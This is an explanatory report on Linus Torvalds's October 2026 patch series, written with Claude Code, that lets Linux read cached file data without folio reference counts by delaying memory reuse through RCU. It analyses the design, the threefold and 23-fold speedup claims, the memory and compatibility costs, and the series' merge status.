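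A smaller change to the same read path was merged. When a program reads a few bytes, the kernel usually needs only one folio, but the lookup code went on to the next entry in the file's index before checking whether it had already found everything. Chi (2026), in *[PATCH 0/2] mm/filemap*, moved the check ahead of that step. In tests with 4 KiB reads, the lookup function's share of the overhead fell from 2.91 to 2.53 percent. The baseline for the October series already included the change, but a saving of about 0.4 percentage points is too small to affect comparisons in which speed doubles or triples.

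### Every reader still writes to the counter

Gladyshev's method works for reads of any size and helps other kernel code that takes references in the same way. The reader holds the folio while copying from it, which avoids the faults that Falcato and Dickins found in Shutsemau's patch. No memory has to sit idle through a grace period.

But each read still changes the shared counter twice. Falcato noted that neither plain addition nor compare-and-exchange scales. In his test, a plain addition took about 80 times longer with 16 threads than with one.

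Gladyshev's results show the same limit. With the patch, 353 threads on the AMD machine together completed only about 25 percent more reads per second than a single thread. Each of their reads took about 260 microseconds on average, compared with 0.9 for a thread running alone. The patch was an improvement, since on the unmodified kernel the 353 threads had completed 28 percent fewer reads per second than one thread. But five threads on the unmodified kernel completed more than three times as many reads per second as 353 on the patched one. On the Intel machine, going from 12 threads to 24 cut the patched kernel's throughput by 44 percent. To remove this bottleneck, a reader must avoid writing to the folio at all, as in the October series.

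## How the October 2026 patches work and what Claude Code wrote

In the October series, a reader copies bytes from a cached folio into the program's memory without changing the folio's reference count. This is safe only because the patches also change how the kernel frees memory. According to Linuxiac, Torvalds titled the commit "mm: read from the page cache without folio references" ("mm" means memory management). *Линус Торвальдс доверил ядро Linux нейросети. Результат удивил даже скептиков* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, describes the commit message in detail.

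The idea dates from February 2023, when Torvalds proposed the rule that "page cache pages are rcu-freed after removing them from the mapping". The mapping is the kernel's record of a file's cached folios. He hoped the kernel could then do without the function that raises a folio's reference count during a lookup.

Wilcox pointed out that other code besides file reads also relied on that function. The kernel takes references to pages in a program's memory, for example so that a device can write to them, and it finds those pages through the program's address map. To do without references there, the kernel would have to delay freeing every page that a program had ever mapped, including pages from drivers. Wilcox thought this would get "a bit tricky".

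The October series appears to avoid this difficulty because it stops taking the reference only for reads of cached files. Other code can still take references, so the delay has to cover only memory that leaves the page cache.

### A read while the kernel reclaims the folio

Take the earlier example of a 16-byte read from page 2 of a file. In outline, the reader now does this:

1. It enters an RCU read section and finds the folio in the file's index.
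2. It checks that the folio contains valid data and that the read stays within the file.
3. It copies the 16 bytes directly into the program's memory.
4. It leaves the read section.

Suppose memory runs low during step 3 and the kernel removes this folio from the cache. An unmodified kernel could immediately reuse its memory for other data. With the patches, according to Antipov, the kernel does not reuse the memory until readers protected by RCU have finished. This delay, called a grace period, begins only once the folio has left the index, so it outlasts every reader that could have found the folio.

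The program may still receive data that another thread has just deleted from the file. This can also happen on the ordinary path if the deletion comes just after the reader raises the count and checks the folio. In both cases the bytes were in the file when the read began.

RCU does not record which folio each reader is using, so the kernel must wait for every reader that was active when the grace period began, including those reading other files. A short read took about half a microsecond in Shutsemau's tests, while McKenney put grace periods at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The kernel may therefore set the memory aside for 20,000 times as long as one reader needs it, or longer.

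### What the reader still has to check

Delayed reuse guarantees that the memory has not been reassigned, but the memory may not yet contain the requested data. When a program reads part of a file that is not in the cache, the kernel adds a folio to the index before the data arrives from disk. A second reader can find that folio but must not copy from it yet, because it may still contain whatever was in the memory before. A flag on the folio shows when its data is up to date.

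The reader also needs the file's length. If a file is 10,010 bytes long, only the first 1,818 bytes of page 2 belong to it, so a 16-byte read starting at byte 10,000 must stop after 10 bytes.

Both of the earlier copy-first patches made checks of this kind and used the ordinary path if any check failed. A reader in the October series needs the same information, but the press accounts do not list the exact checks in its code.

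The reader should no longer need the ordinary path's check that the folio still belongs to the file at that position, because delayed reuse means the folio it found in the index cannot be put to another use until the reader has finished with it.

### When the program's own memory is missing

The program supplies a buffer, an area of its own memory to receive the data. Antipov writes that if the page of memory behind that buffer is not present, the new method's direct copy fails and the kernel reads the data again in the old way.

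A missing page is normal. When a program asks for more memory, Linux usually reserves a range of addresses and supplies physical memory only when the program first uses each page. The kernel may also have moved a page to disk to free memory. On the ordinary path, the copy pauses until the kernel supplies the page, and the reference count protects the folio during the pause.

Supplying a page can mean waiting for a disk, which a reader generally can't do inside an RCU read section, so the reader has to abandon the copy, leave the section and start again with a reference. A copy that fails halfway may leave some bytes in the program's buffer, but they come from the right file, so the ordinary path can safely finish the read.

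How often this happens should depend on how a program manages its buffers. If it repeatedly reads into the same buffer, only the first read into each page of the buffer should fail. A program that asks for fresh memory before every read could trigger the fallback each time, and the wasted attempts would then make it slower than on an unmodified kernel.

Shutsemau's patch didn't have this problem because it made its final copy, from the kernel's buffer to the program, after the read section, when it could wait for a missing page.

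The October series needs no such buffer, as OpenNET also reported, so it avoids the second copy. Shutsemau limited fast reads to 1,024 bytes because the kernel stack is small, and that reason no longer applies. The new code may have a size limit for other reasons. Linuxiac wrote only that it allows "certain reads" without a reference, and the published tests used 16-byte reads.

### Preventing reuse compared with detecting it

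All three ways of reading have to deal with the possibility that a folio's memory gets a new owner:

| Method | What the reader does first | Protection against wrong data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | Raises a reference count, possibly on memory that has a new owner | It checks the folio before copying |
| Shutsemau's patch | Copies the contents, possibly from memory that has a new owner | It checks a sequence count before giving the copy to the program |
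| October series | Copies the contents directly to the program | The kernel does not reuse the memory until the reader has finished |

The new approach fixes several faults that reviewers found in the copy-first patches. The failed copy that Falcato described and the leak of secret kernel data that Wilcox described could happen only if the memory was reallocated during the read, which the delay now prevents. The delay also resolves Hildenbrand's worry about hardware protection, as long as the protection changes only after the kernel has reallocated the memory.

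Dickins's objection about migration is harder to settle. Migration escaped Shutsemau's sequence count because it does not delete the old folio in the usual way. For the October series, how a folio leaves the index matters less than what happens to its old memory. If the delay applies wherever the kernel frees a cached folio, it covers migration too. A reader might then copy from the old location while another thread writes to the new one, but it would only get the data as it was a moment earlier. The press accounts do not mention migration, so it is unclear whether the patches handle it this way.

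Chinner's objection still stands. When a thread overwrites part of a folio with zeros during a read, the memory keeps the same owner, so delayed reuse has no effect.

Under Shutsemau's patch, removing one folio from the cache forced other reads of the same file to restart. The October scheme can also avoid this, because the memory those reads are using stays intact.

The patches could leak data if memory can leave the page cache and be reused without the delay. Shutsemau's patch made a final check before the program saw the data. The October series sends the bytes directly to the program, so in that case the program could immediately receive data from another file or another program. Reviewers have to check every place where the kernel releases cached memory, and most of those places are far from the code that reads files.

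Antipov reports that Torvalds listed several such issues as unresolved, including the behaviour of some data-transfer mechanisms and the need for further analysis on s390, IBM's mainframe architecture. Antipov does not explain them, so it is unclear whether they are safety problems.

The two designs also differ in which workloads they affect. Shutsemau's code does extra work mainly when a program makes a short read. The October series changes how long the kernel keeps memory for every workload that uses the page cache. A program that creates and deletes many large files leaves memory waiting for grace periods even if it never makes a short read.

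For these reasons, the delay addresses the reviewers' safety objections better, but it is a much larger change to the kernel. Hildenbrand asked for this approach in October 2025, when Torvalds was still defending Shutsemau's patch, and Torvalds had adopted it a year later.

### What the eight patches contain

The press accounts describe the eight-patch series as a whole, not patch by patch. According to them, some of the code delays the reuse of cached memory, and some adds the new way of reading, which falls back to the ordinary path when a copy fails. Other changes deal with memory shortages. Antipov reports that an earlier version made the kernel kill programs too soon in a test on a system with 2 GB of memory, and that it passed after further changes.

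Claude Code and Torvalds therefore produced at least one version before the published series. The accounts don't show how many, or which of the eight patches contain the changes for low memory.

The new way of reading depends on the delay. Without it, readers would copy from memory that could be reused for something else at any moment, and they would neither hold a reference to that memory nor check it afterward. Maintainers could in principle accept the delay first, but on its own it would only keep memory idle.

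### What Claude Code did and what Torvalds did

According to Linuxiac, Torvalds wrote in the commit message that the code, the test programs, the review behind the list of known problems and the first draft of the message "were done with an LLM coding assistant (Claude Code) under my direction". LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI system Claude Code runs on.

He added, "The measurements were run on my machine." Rudra and Linuxiac both took this to mean that he ran them himself. That is the natural reading, though he specified only the machine.

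The words "done with" leave some doubt about how much of the final code came from Claude Code unchanged. Antipov wrote that the AI wrote the code, while Linuxiac wrote more cautiously that it "assisted with generating the implementation". In his statement, Torvalds didn't say how many lines he changed or what instructions he gave. The statement does show that Claude Code had a substantial part in the work, which included the tests and the review as well as the patches.

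The central idea was Torvalds's own, from 2023, although a commenter below OpenNET's report credited language models with finding solutions that humans had failed to reach for decades. Nobody had published a full implementation with measurements until Claude Code helped produce one that other developers could test.

Because Claude Code was used for the code, the tests and the review, a mistake about how some part of the kernel releases memory could appear in all three. The tests would then pass and the review would miss it. The review did produce a substantial list of problems. But outside reviewers found the most serious faults in Shutsemau's patch within ten days of its posting, and the October series needs the same kind of scrutiny.

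According to Antipov, Torvalds had not yet run the patches with KASAN, a kernel tool that detects use of memory after the kernel has freed it, which is the kind of mistake the delay is meant to prevent. Torvalds invited other developers to examine the choices he considered debatable.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of AI in the kernel, quotes the news site LWN as reporting that Torvalds ends each AI coding session with a cleanup pass lasting a couple of hours. During this pass the tool makes sure, for instance, that the comments match the code. It is not known whether he did this for the October series. Such a pass would make the patches easier to review, but it would not replace tests by other people.

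The same post quotes LWN as saying that kernel maintainers agreed to drop the requirement for an "Assisted-by" tag on patches written with language models. The maintainers still wanted to know how a developer had made a patch, and proposed putting this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series. LPAR objected that nobody would then be able to tell whether AI-written code had introduced a defect. The worry is reasonable, because cover letters are separate from the source code unless a maintainer copies their text into it. In the October branch, Torvalds put the disclosure in a commit message, so anyone who downloads the branch's history also gets it.

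### Why Torvalds used AI for this problem

There is no confirmed statement from Torvalds about why he used Claude Code for this problem. PCWPlus' *A Linux alkotója is lelkesen fejleszt AI segítségével*, a Hungarian news report, explains only his interest in the problem, relating that he had drafted a possible fix in 2024 and recently decided to tackle it in earnest.

Torvalds spoke about AI in general at a conference in Prague on 9 October, the day before the commit's date. Rudra quotes him as saying "I actually really like using AI". Torvalds said he had once thought the tools were not very good but had changed his mind. He said they work well as long as people treat them as tools, and that they made programming more enjoyable for him.

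At the same event he said, "I use AI to do the things that I'm bad at." He was talking about the user interface of a guitar pedal project, which he had written in C and wanted to look more modern. The remark is a poor explanation for the October series, because Torvalds had written a patch for the same read function himself in 2024 and had argued over its details with other developers for two years.

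According to Rudra, AI had already helped Torvalds fix a bug in the driver for Intel's Xe graphics hardware in August 2026, although Tom's Hardware called the October series his first patch written with the help of a language model. The October series was a much more ambitious use of AI, because it changed when the kernel can reuse the memory behind every cached file.

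## Who measured the speedups, and on what

Press reports give two speedups for the October series, threefold and 23-fold. The threefold figure comes from Torvalds's commit message, which describes the machine and workload. The 23-fold figure appeared on 16 October, and nobody seems to have published the test behind it.

### The laptop test

Torvalds used a laptop with an Intel Core i7-8565U, a 2018 processor with four cores that can each run two threads at once. He had switched off some of the kernel's defences against processor security flaws. One, four or eight threads repeatedly read 16 bytes from the same cached file on an ext4 filesystem. Antipov gives the results as ranges, and the speedups and times below are calculated from them.

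| Threads | Unmodified, million reads/s | Patched, million reads/s | Speedup | Nanoseconds per read, unmodified | Nanoseconds per read, patched |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7.9–8.1 | 8.8–8.9 | 1.09–1.13 | 123–127 | 112–114 |
| 4 | 8.9–11.6 | 25–26 | 2.2–2.9 | 345–449 | 154–160 |
| 8 | 9.9–10.4 | 30–33 | 2.9–3.3 | 769–808 | 242–267 |

Without the patches, eight threads on the laptop complete 10 million reads per second in total, so each thread finishes a read every 800 nanoseconds. A thread running alone on the same kernel needs about 125 nanoseconds, so seven other readers make each read take more than six times as long. With the patches, the eight threads complete about 32 million reads per second, or one every 250 nanoseconds in each thread.

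On the unmodified kernel, eight threads completed only about 27 percent more reads than one thread. With the patches, they completed about 3.6 times as many as one thread. An eightfold increase was not possible because two threads on the same core compete for its circuits even when they share no data. The four-thread test avoided this by putting each thread on its own core.

A lone thread gained about 10 percent, even with no other thread to wait for, because it saved about 12 nanoseconds by not raising and lowering the count. The gain is close to what Shutsemau measured for short reads without contention. The patched kernel is unlikely to have been fast only because it skipped most of the work of a read, since a lone thread would then have sped up much more.

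The published ranges are not error estimates, and the press accounts don't give the number of runs behind them. The four-thread results on the unmodified kernel varied by 30 percent, so the speedup at four threads is uncertain. Still, the slowest patched result was faster than the fastest unmodified one in all three tests.

With eight threads, the number of processor cycles per read fell from about 2,950 to 725, according to Antipov. That is a factor of four, while throughput rose by a factor of three. A change in clock speed would explain the difference, since 2,950 cycles in 800 nanoseconds is about 3.7 GHz and 725 cycles in 250 nanoseconds is 2.9 GHz. If the cycle counts and times come from the same runs, the processor ran more than 20 percent slower in the patched test. Laptops often slow down to limit heat and power use, and cores that copy data probably use more power than cores that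 wait for a cache line. A desktop with better cooling might therefore have shown a throughput gain closer to fourfold.

### What the 99.92 percent measures

Torvalds also recorded how often cache lines bounced between cores. Intel processors report this as a "Load HITM" event, meaning that a load hit a modified line in another core's cache. Antipov writes that with eight threads on the unmodified kernel, competition for the reference count caused 99.92 percent of the recorded events.

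Removing the counter saved about 550 of the 800 nanoseconds that each read took, or 69 percent. OpenNET reported a different share of time.

The patches cut the number of recorded events from 30,538 to 101. These must be samples, since eight threads on the unmodified kernel complete 30,538 reads in about three milliseconds. A fall of more than 99 percent is still strong evidence that the patches removed the contention they targeted, and that the speedup did not come from a chance change in how the compiler arranged the code.

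One person made all these measurements on one machine, using test programs that Claude Code wrote. The throughput, cycle counts and cache events are consistent with each other, which makes a gross mistake unlikely. The measurements cannot show how the patches behave on other hardware, and Antipov reports that Torvalds had not tried any.

### How other work reduces the gain

The test threads did almost nothing except read. Any other work that a program does for each read takes the same time on both kernels, so it reduces the speedup. Suppose that each thread spends *W* nanoseconds on other work between reads. Using the laptop's eight-thread times, the speedup can be at most:

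(*W* + 800) / (*W* + 250)

| Other work per read | Largest possible speedup |
|---:|---:|
| None | 3.2 times |
| 200 nanoseconds | 2.2 times |
| 1 microsecond | 1.4 times |
| 10 microseconds | 1.05 times |
| 100 microseconds | 1.005 times |

The real gain would usually be smaller, because threads doing other work seldom reach the counter at the same time. If each thread does 10 microseconds of other work between reads, eight threads make at most 0.8 million reads per second in total. The unmodified kernel handled 10 million per second in the test, so the threads would hardly ever wait for each other. Each read would then save little more than the 12 nanoseconds that a lone thread saved, or about 0.1 percent of the total time.

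The disabled defences matter for the same reason. Some of them make the processor do extra work each time a program enters or leaves the kernel, which happens on every read. If they added 200 nanoseconds per read, an illustrative figure, the patched kernel's rate would fall from 32 million reads per second to about 18 million. The unmodified kernel would slow down less, because the extra work would partly replace time the threads spend waiting for the counter. Its rate would stay between 8 and 10 million, so the speedup would drop to about twofold.

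Switching the defences off is a reasonable way to isolate the counter's overhead, but most computers run with them on. The accounts of the test don't list which defences Torvalds disabled, and nobody has published results with the usual settings.

### Where the 23-fold figure came from

Tom's Hardware reported in a headline on 16 October 2026 that a "synthetic test clocks 23x performance leap". A synthetic test exercises a single operation rather than a real application. The headline doesn't give the tester, machine or number of threads. The French site Developpez also put the figure in the headline of its report, *Malgré les réticences, Linus Torvalds publie son premier correctif*. In its summary, the site predicted a much more modest effect in practice, mainly on servers.

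On 17 October PCWPlus wrote that Torvalds had measured the 23-fold gain himself and had warned that it would be much lower in real use. Its only listed source is Tom's Hardware, so it is not independent confirmation. No message from Torvalds with this figure is known. The reports of 12 and 13 October, which drew on his commit message, mention the threefold gain but not the 23-fold one. Who ran the 23-fold test is therefore unconfirmed, as are the machine, the thread count and the version of the patches.

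The laptop test cannot have produced the 23-fold speedup. The unmodified kernel reached 10 million reads per second, so a 23-fold gain would require 230 million, or one read every 35 nanoseconds in each of eight threads. A single thread on the patched kernel took 113 nanoseconds per read. Even if all eight threads had run at that speed, the laptop would have reached only about 71 million reads per second, a sevenfold gain.

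A larger machine could produce such a gain. Torvalds expected servers with many processors to benefit more than his laptop, though Antipov notes that Torvalds had not tested this. Gladyshev's results support the expectation. On his servers, the unmodified kernel's total throughput eventually fell as he added readers, which leaves much more lost throughput to recover.

Gladyshev and Gorbunov, in *[PATCH v5 0/2] mm*, also report that the unmodified kernel completed fewer reads per second when the threads spread from one AMD processor to a second. It completed 1.62 million reads per second with 97 threads, 1.37 million with 105 (some of them on the second processor), and 1.01 million with 136.

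A rough upper limit for each machine comes from assuming that every thread could read as fast as one thread alone:

| Machine | Threads | Unmodified kernel, million reads/s | All threads at full speed, million reads/s | Upper limit of the gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Torvalds's laptop | 8 | 10 | 71 | 7 times |
| Gladyshev's Intel server | 24 | 2.33 | 32 | 14 times |
| Gladyshev's AMD server | 10 | 1.70 | 11 | 6 times |
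| Gladyshev's AMD server | 49 | 1.49 | 53 | 35 times |
| Gladyshev's AMD server | 168 | 0.88 | 181 | 200 times |

The calculation uses the speed of a single thread, on the patched kernel for the laptop and on the unmodified kernel for the servers, because no one has published a test of the October series on those servers. No real system would reach these limits, because threads also share memory, power and other parts of the kernel. But a 23-fold gain would be plausible on a server with several dozen cores if every core read the same page continuously.

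The figure may well be a correct result from a large machine. Torvalds had a 32-core machine in 2024 and could have run a later test on something similar. But without details of the test, readers can't compare the figure with the threefold gain or use it to predict what another user would see.

### Tests by other people

No kernel developer appears to have published an independent benchmark of the October series. No results are known from Intel's kernel test robot, an automated service that tests kernel changes and emails developers about speedups and slowdowns. Phoronix, a news site known for its Linux benchmarks, covered the branch, and Rudra credits it as a source for his article, but it is not known to have benchmarked the patches. The unexplained 23-fold figure could come from one of these groups, which would make it the only independent result so far.

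No one has published a comparison of the October series with the earlier patches on the same machine. The October series avoids the second copy in Shutsemau's patch, so it should take slightly less time per read. The existing figures can't be used to check this, because the processors, thread counts and kernel versions all differ.

Such a comparison would help the maintainers choose between the designs. If Shutsemau's patch were nearly as fast, the reasons to prefer the October series would be its safety and any speedup on longer reads.

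### Databases, web servers and shared libraries

The three examples in Tom's Hardware all involve heavily shared files, but programs often access the data in ways the laptop test did not measure.

In a message that Torvalds answered in April 2026, Wilcox suggested that the reference count could be the bottleneck only if reads were small. In Shutsemau's measurements of the unmodified kernel, contention slowed reads of a whole 4,096-byte page about as much as one-byte reads, so "small" can include a full page. Larger reads might therefore benefit too if the October series handles them without a reference, but the published tests cover only 16-byte reads.

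Where the threads read matters more, because they contend only when they use the same folio at nearly the same time. Shutsemau found little contention when 16 threads read from a 1 MiB file instead of a single page. A program that spreads its reads over a large file would probably gain about 10 percent, as the single thread did, and only for the time it spends inside the read function.

Many large databases keep frequently used data in their own cache. PostgreSQL, for example, copies 8 KiB blocks from the page cache into memory that all its processes share. The busiest blocks usually stay there, so the database seldom has to read them through the kernel again. Other databases bypass the page cache with O_DIRECT. Workloads that rely on the kernel for caching, such as the customer's log that Wilcox described in 2024, are the most likely to benefit.

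SQLite, a small database that many applications include, makes a read very similar to the one Torvalds tested. In its default mode, a program that returns to a database file reads 16 bytes from the file's header to check whether another program has changed it. Many programs using one SQLite file thus read the same 16 bytes repeatedly. However, SQLite also locks the file before each of these reads, and the programs can delay each other during locking too. The October series does not reduce that delay.

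**Web servers.** Many web servers use a system call named sendfile, which passes cached data to the network without first copying it into the server's own memory. The kernel still needs a reference in this case, because it has to keep the data until the network hardware has sent it, long after an RCU read section would have ended. Servers that read files in the ordinary way could benefit, especially when thousands of requests need the same popular image or script. But handling a web request usually takes tens of microseconds or more, so judging by the table of other work, the gain would probably be a few percent at best on a machine like the laptop.

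**Shared libraries** are files of common code that many programs use at once. Linux normally maps a library into each program's memory, and the processor then fetches instructions directly from the cached pages without calling the kernel's read function. Most library use therefore doesn't run the code Torvalds changed. The exception is at startup, when the program loader reads the first few hundred bytes of each library to learn how to map it. Many programs starting together do read the same page, but starting a program takes hundreds of microseconds, and avoiding the counter would save perhaps one or two microseconds on the laptop.

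The closest evidence from ordinary work comes from the 2025 patch. A kernel build starts thousands of short-lived programs that read many of the same files, and Shutsemau and Torvalds, in *[PATCH] mm/filemap*, reported that the build became only about 1 percent faster, although contended short reads had sped up almost threefold. The October series uses a different method and could do better or worse. A large server might also gain more than these estimates suggest, because each wait for the counter lasts longer there. To find out, someone would have to run a real database or web server on both kernels with the usual defences switched on, and nobody has published such a test.

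## What became slower, and what was done about it

Torvalds's published tests of the October series show no slowdown, but they cover only repeated 16-byte reads, the kind he set out to speed up. According to Linuxiac, much of his commit message is about unresolved issues, including memory allocation behaviour, compatibility, possible regressions and the performance lost by delaying memory reuse.

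The press accounts do not give a percentage for any of these regressions. The list came from Claude Code's review of the code, so some entries may be predictions rather than observed problems. In one test, an earlier version did kill programs too soon on a system with 2 GB of memory.

| Problem | Evidence | Published size | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work when a read meets missing memory | Reported as a known cost | None | The kernel repeats the read in the ordinary way; the extra work remains |
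| Memory idle during the grace period | Follows from the design | None | Left open |
| Programs killed too soon with 2 GB of memory | Seen in a test of an earlier version | None | Changed before publication, after which the test passed |
| Changes in how the kernel allocates memory | Listed as unresolved | None | Left open |
| Some data-transfer mechanisms, and IBM's s390 | Listed as needing more analysis | None | Left open |

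### Reads that meet missing memory

Linuxiac reported that the patches add overhead in some cases, "especially when reads encounter missing memory pages". This could refer to two different situations.

In the first case, the requested part of the file is not in the page cache. The new code searches the file's index, finds nothing and falls back to the ordinary path, which repeats the search and then reads from disk. The wasted lookup should take less time than a complete cached read, which took a single thread about 113 nanoseconds on Torvalds's laptop. Even a fast solid-state drive usually needs tens of microseconds to deliver data, so the slowdown would be well under 1 percent.

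In the second case, the file data is in the cache but the program's own buffer has no physical memory behind it yet, so the direct copy fails and the kernel starts again on the ordinary path. The processor raises two page faults (signals that an address has no memory behind it), one during the failed copy and one during the repeat, when the kernel supplies the page. The slowdown can be much larger than in the first case. Antipov's description of the commit message fits this second case.

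Nobody has published the cost of a failed attempt. Suppose, as an illustration, that it adds 300 nanoseconds. A lone thread on the laptop saved about 12 nanoseconds on each successful read, so one failure would cancel the gain from 25 successes. Whether a program gains or loses then depends on how it fills its buffer:

- A program that reuses one small buffer has at most a failure or two at the start. Torvalds's test threads probably worked this way, in which case his results would not show the cost.
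- A program that fills new memory 16 bytes at a time has one failure in every 256 reads, because only the first read into each page fails. It still gains.
- A program that fills new memory with longer reads has more failures. Under these assumptions, a lone thread would start to lose at about 160 bytes per read.
- A program that reads a full page at a time into new memory fails on every read. If such a read normally takes a microsecond, it would become about 30 percent slower.

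With eight threads contending on the laptop, each successful read saved about 550 nanoseconds, more than the time one failure would add. The programs most likely to slow down are therefore those that read files with a single thread into newly allocated memory, as many ordinary programs do. Large memory pages would reduce the slowdown, since one 2 MiB page replaces 512 small ones and causes one failure instead of 512.

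The kernel could avoid the failure by touching the buffer before entering the read section, but this would add a little work to every read. The press accounts don't mention such a change.

### How much memory sits idle

*Линус Торвальдс тестирует использование искусственного интеллекта для создания изменений в ядре* (2026), a news item on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, describes the kernel as keeping a page until the reading thread has finished copying. This understates the drawback of delayed reuse, because pages that no thread is reading must also wait before they can be reused.

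The amount of idle memory is roughly the rate at which data leaves the cache multiplied by the length of the wait. No one has published either number for the October series. For the wait, the table uses 20 and 200 milliseconds, based on the best available estimate, McKenney's from 2024, of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The first rate is the write speed that Chamberlain reported for his server, because a server whose memory is full must remove old data about as fast as it writes new data. The other rows are illustrative.

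| Machine | Memory | Data replaced per second | Idle, 20 ms wait | Idle, 200 ms wait | Share of memory, 200 ms wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chamberlain's server | 1,100 GB | 7.5 GB | 150 MB | 1.5 GB | 0.14% |
| Laptop with a fast drive | 16 GB | 3 GB | 60 MB | 600 MB | 4% |
| Small machine, slower drive | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | 10 MB | 100 MB | 5% |
| Small machine, fast drive | 2 GB | 3 GB | 60 MB | 600 MB | 30% |

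The large server has the most idle memory but can easily spare it. A small machine with fast storage is worse off because it replaces data quickly and has little memory to spare. A machine whose files all fit in memory loses almost nothing, because it replaces almost no data.

Deleting a large cached file can make the kernel drop several gigabytes of cached data in a fraction of a second. An unmodified kernel makes most of that memory available immediately. The patches delay this until after the grace period, so the effect is temporary and matters only if another program needs the memory in the meantime.

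### Why a machine short of memory can stall

In a hypothetical example, a machine has 2 GB of memory, of which 40 MB is free and most of the rest holds cached files. A program starts to read a very large file at 1 GB per second, so it needs 1 MB of memory every millisecond. The kernel removes old cached data at the same rate, and the wait is 100 milliseconds.

| Time | Unmodified kernel | With delayed reuse |
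|---:|---|---|
| 0 ms | 40 MB free | 40 MB free |
| 20 ms | 40 MB free, because each removed megabyte is available at once | 20 MB free, 20 MB waiting |
| 40 ms | 40 MB free | Nothing free, 40 MB waiting |
| 40–100 ms | Reading continues | Reading stops; removing more old data does not help yet |
| 100 ms | Reading continues | The first memory becomes available again |

If only those 40 MB circulate, and each megabyte is unavailable for 100 milliseconds after every use, the program can read at most 400 MB per second. To return to full speed, the kernel has to remove another 60 MB of cached data in advance, so that 100 MB is always waiting. The slowdown is brief, but the cache stays smaller afterwards, and other programs have to read some of their files from disk again.

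The stall can also make the kernel kill a program too soon. When memory runs out, the kernel tries to reclaim some, and after a limited number of failed attempts it kills a program to free its memory. With delayed reuse, an attempt may remove cached data but produce no usable memory for another tenth of a second. This probably explains why the earlier version killed programs too soon on the 2 GB system.

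It isn't clear from the press accounts which changes then let the system pass the test. Overstreet's 2024 idea of counting the memory waiting to be freed would let the kernel detect that more memory would soon be available. His other suggestion, speeding up RCU, would shorten the wait, but this usually means interrupting other processors, which would delay whatever they were running.

The passed test is good evidence that the worst symptom was gone on that system. It is weak evidence about speed, because a program can survive a memory shortage but run slowly during it. It also doesn't show whether the problem remains in containers, which are groups of programs that run under their own memory limit. If waiting memory still counts towards that limit, a container limited to 256 MB could have 100 MB of it tied up, even on a server with plenty of free memory. The press accounts do not address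 this.

Delayed freeing has worked well for Chinner in the kernel's other caches, but this is only partly reassuring, because those caches are usually much smaller than the page cache and replace less data per second. The 2 GB test is the only known result so far of the experiment McKenney asked for.

### Effects on memory allocation

Linuxiac lists memory allocation behaviour separately from the overhead of delayed reuse but does not explain the difference. Delaying reuse could affect allocation in several ways even when little memory is idle.

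The kernel often removes cached data in small batches, such as 32 pages (128 KiB). If a program needs 1 GiB and the kernel waits 100 milliseconds after each batch, supplying the memory would take almost 14 minutes. If the kernel instead removes all the data first and waits once, the wait adds only about 100 milliseconds. Any usable version of the patches must therefore change when the kernel waits, as well as when it frees memory.

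Some parts of the kernel can't wait for memory. A network driver that needs memory for an incoming packet may have to take it from the free reserve immediately or drop the packet. If more memory is waiting to be freed and less is free, the reserve has to be larger to give the same protection.

Recently freed memory is also faster to use. On an unmodified kernel, the next page a processor core receives is often the one it has just freed, and the page's contents may still be in the core's own small cache. A program that creates and deletes 100,000 temporary files per second, each 4 KiB long, can therefore use the same few pages over and over. If freed pages had to wait 100 milliseconds before reuse, the program would cycle through 10,000 pages, or about 41 MB. The processor in Torvalds's laptop has 8 MB of shared cache, so much of that memory would have to come from the slower main memory each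 time. The delay would slow this program with almost no benefit, because the program never has to read the same page from several threads.

The kernel merges adjacent free pages into the larger blocks it needs for large folios and 2 MiB pages. A single waiting page can prevent a 2 MiB block from forming until its wait ends. Programs that depend on large pages might therefore get them less often, though only measurements could show whether the effect is noticeable.

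The delay also adds some bookkeeping, because RCU has to track each removed folio until its wait ends. At 1 GB per second, the kernel removes about 244,000 folios per second if each holds one 4 KiB page, but about 15,000 if each is 64 KiB. The overhead should therefore depend on the filesystem, since filesystems use different folio sizes.

### Compatibility problems could mean wrong data

The compatibility concerns are more serious than the slowdowns above because a mistake here could make a program receive wrong data. In kernel development, that also counts as a regression.

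The unnamed data-transfer mechanisms plausibly include splice, a system call that moves data between files and pipes without copying it through the program. Splice has sometimes been able to take a page out of the page cache and give it to a new owner. On an unmodified kernel, a reader's reference to the page prevents this. A reader in the October series holds no reference, and delaying only the freeing of pages would not protect it either, because the page changes owner without being freed. The new owner could then overwrite the page while the reader is still copying it.

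If this is the problem, the kernel could fix compatibility by refusing such transfers and copying the data instead. That would be safe, but it would make those transfers slower.

No known message from Wilcox confirms that the series avoids the difficulty with mapped pages that he raised with Torvalds in 2023.

For s390, the accounts do not say whether Torvalds was worried about safety or speed, and they mention no test on such a machine.

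Torvalds had not yet done a KASAN run. It would be a useful next step, but a clean result would not rule out every fault. KASAN can catch a read from memory that is free at that moment, but it may miss the same read once the kernel has reallocated the memory.

### What other people found after 10 October

Neither Intel's kernel test robot nor any reviewer on the mailing lists is known to have reported a regression in the October series. This is only weak evidence that the patches are harmless, because no independent benchmark is known that could have revealed a slowdown.

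The reaction reported in the press was about how Torvalds wrote the patches, not which workloads became slower. On 16 October, Tom's Hardware reported that supporters and opponents of AI in the kernel were still bickering.

Torvalds said in Prague that AI was improving the code base but that the work it created for maintainers had become a real problem, Rudra reported. A published list of known problems saves reviewers some of that work, but they still have to measure the effect of each problem. The most informative tests would be reading files larger than memory, creating and deleting many small files, and reading with one thread into new buffers, all of which are quite unlike the laptop benchmark.

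No later version of the series is known, and there is no evidence that Torvalds has since fixed any of the problems he left open.

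## Whether the patches were merged after Linux 7.3

As of 5 December 2026, there is no evidence that any of the eight patches entered Linux 7.4 or joined the queue for Linux 7.5, or that Torvalds or anyone else has rejected them. They most likely remain in the branch where he published them.

### The chronology

On 12 October, two days after the commit's date, Linuxiac warned readers that the series was not a finished optimization in mainline and called its future uncertain. Linux 7.3 was then about a week from release, since its second release candidate had come out around 6 September and a weekly schedule would put the final version on 18 October. By 19 October Torvalds was merging features for 7.4, according to Kernel Dispatch's *Richer coredumps, faster opens, and io_uring hardening land in mainline* (2026), a daily summary of kernel changes.

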